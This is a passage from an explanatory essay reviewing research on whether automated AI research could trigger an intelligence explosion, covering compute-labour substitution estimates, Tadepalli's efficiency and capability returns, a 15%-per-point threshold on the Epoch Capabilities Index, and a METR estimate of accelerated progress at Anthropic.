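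Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They reasoned that when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will shift strongly towards compute. They combined estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024, then fitted two models to the data.

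In the simpler model, research uses raw compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, companies used far more of it per employee, so the two look like good substitutes. A software-driven explosion is then possible if the returns to research are high enough.

In the other model, research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers can't replace these experiments at all. Compute got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of one frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

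Suppose a company has enough compute for ten experimental training runs the size of its best model's, and better algorithms then make training ten times as efficient. If researchers can learn what they need from models as capable as the old one, each run takes a tenth of the compute and the company can do 100. But the company may use the new algorithms to train a far better model on the same number of chips. If researchers then have to test their ideas on models nearly as capable as the new one, each run takes as much compute as before, and the company can still do only ten. The better software produces more automated researchers in both cases, so in the second case more researchers have to share the same ten runs.

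In Whitfill and Wu's model with frontier experiments, an explosion on fixed compute can happen only if improvements make further proportional improvements easier to find. If that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without automation. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and the history of research in most fields supports them.

The data can't settle which model is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their frontier model, this means assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, which makes the estimate near zero very fragile. If the simpler model were correct,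 adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work on improvements that need little training, such as better instructions for a finished model or better software around it. They could also learn more from small models. OpenAI has already predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

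But experimenting on small models doesn't remove the limit if those models must stay a fixed fraction of frontier size. If a thousandth of frontier size is always enough, the company can run 1,000 times as many experiments as it could at full size, but that number doesn't rise as the frontier advances. To escape the limit, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. They might manage this, since a cleverer researcher can presumably learn more from the same result, but some methods that work on small models will fail on large ones.

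Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues note that frontier runs can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that automated researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But efficiency gains that a company uses to shorten runs can't also be used to improve the model, so r has to be high enough to allow for both.

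### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Another problem with the usual model is that it treats research as a single quantity that more workers can always increase. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But if a system can't choose a good research question, a million copies of it may be no better at choosing one than a single copy.

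Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into two parts. Capability, in his narrow sense, is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. If a system gets better at a task it could already do, he counts the gain as efficiency.

An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks with almost no compute, but the people doing the rest still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the work, but the chips can't run any more automated researchers, so the company has to spread the same number over more tasks.

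For each part he calculates a return similar to r, with 1 as the dividing line. His estimate for efficiency comes from two growth rates. The efficiency of AI systems has improved by about 2.5 times a year and research staff has grown by about 2.4 times. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86, so

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the process.

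The capability estimate takes more steps, because nobody has a public list of all the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead:

1. Since 2023, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days.
2. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute.
3. From the times people took on 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates how much research work consists of long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.
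4. Research needs every kind of task, so reducing the human share raises the possible output by a larger proportion.

This gives capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research divides the human share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold, but output reaches that ceiling only with enough automated researchers.

The capability figure looks well above 1, but it depends on METR's self-contained tasks being representative of AI research, which also takes judgement about what to study. Tadepalli also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, which METR's results contradict. Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons overstate performance on real research. If they overstate it by a constant factor, that wouldn't matter much, because the calculation uses only the growth rate. But if horizons on real research took more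 than about 15 months to double, and Tadepalli's other figures stayed the same, capability returns would fall below 1.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs for each from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the simulations and capability returns in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49%, and those are the simulations with an explosion. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is the share of simulations that produce an explosion given his ranges, not the probability of one.

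The outcome of the simulations depends most on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency also disagree most about this rate.

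The model's largest omission, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is experiment and training compute. It includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of either of the other two would stop an explosion. It also leaves out complete automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks, and it gives no special role to AI systems that choose research directions better than any person could.

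Counting experiment compute as a research input could easily change the result, since efficiency returns are so close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grew at that rate and mattered as much as staff, total research input would have grown about 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and efficiency returns would be about 0.9 instead of 1.07. In a future with fixed compute, the experiment half of that input would also stop growing. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows how much experiments contributed, but it shows that a figure of 1.07 gives little support to either side.

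### How much a better model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and how large that increase would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. This approach lets them avoid describing every task.

Their threshold is about 15%. From past models, they estimate that one more point takes about 15% more effective compute. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 15% more research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. If a new model raises research effort by 15% per point, each point therefore leads to just enough progress for one more. Above 15%, each point leads to more progress than the next one requires.

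For comparison, they look at the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the period began, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, research effort would have had to rise more than ninefold.

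Even 9% per point is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and a faster engineer still has to wait for compute. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not in a self-sustaining acceleration over this period.

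But an average can hide a recent change. Suppose AI had made engineers only 1.5 times as productive after the first 11 of those 16 points, and four times as productive after all 16. The gain over the last five points would be more than 20% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Neither paper has the data to show when a system will cross it.

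The loop could also start and then stall. If training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient but can't improve the other, the total compute needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. It is most likely where AI systems can check an improvement with little compute, for example when they make a program run faster, and less likely where they have to train a large model to find out whether a new design works.

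Fixed training compute could stop even a steady supply of good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past methods gave larger gains on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, with A for the quality of the algorithms, T for training compute and C for capability:

C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

At first, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A is larger than T, capability stays at T × T however much the algorithms improve. Real methods are unlikely to follow such a strict rule, but if they follow it even partly, very capable automated researchers could discover algorithms that bring little benefit until the company has more chips.

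A shortage of data could hold back AI research less than other subjects because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI systems can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could stay narrow for some time, with rapid gains in programming, mathematics and algorithm design but much slower ones elsewhere. It could spread later, for instance if the systems discovered a way to learn from far less data.

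Compute won't stay fixed, since companies can use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate feedback loop. It could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but its speed would be limited by how quickly companies can build factories and power stations and raise money from investors.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR used its access to Anthropic to estimate that progress there was running at 1.9 times its earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed part of the increase to AI and looked for bottlenecks that might limit further gains. Redactions in the published study make it harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has promised its own analysis.

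Even a speedup at the top of that interval would not amount to an intelligence explosion, since a company can work almost twice as fast with AI tools and then stay at that speed.

METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the increase. That makes an explanation based purely on hardware much less likely, but it doesn't show that compute was unimportant. Suppose a company used to gain ten points of capability a year, six from growing training compute and four from better methods. It now gains 19 a year, and training compute still contributes six. Faster growth in training compute explains none of the increase, yet if training compute stopped growing, the company's annual progress would fall by almost a third.

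The other 13 points might also depend on compute, both for experiments and for running the AI systems that help with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If something similar happened at Anthropic, part of the gain that appears to come from AI labour would also come from using more chips for research.

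Companies could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing what they achieve, although the experiment would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI systems in place of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
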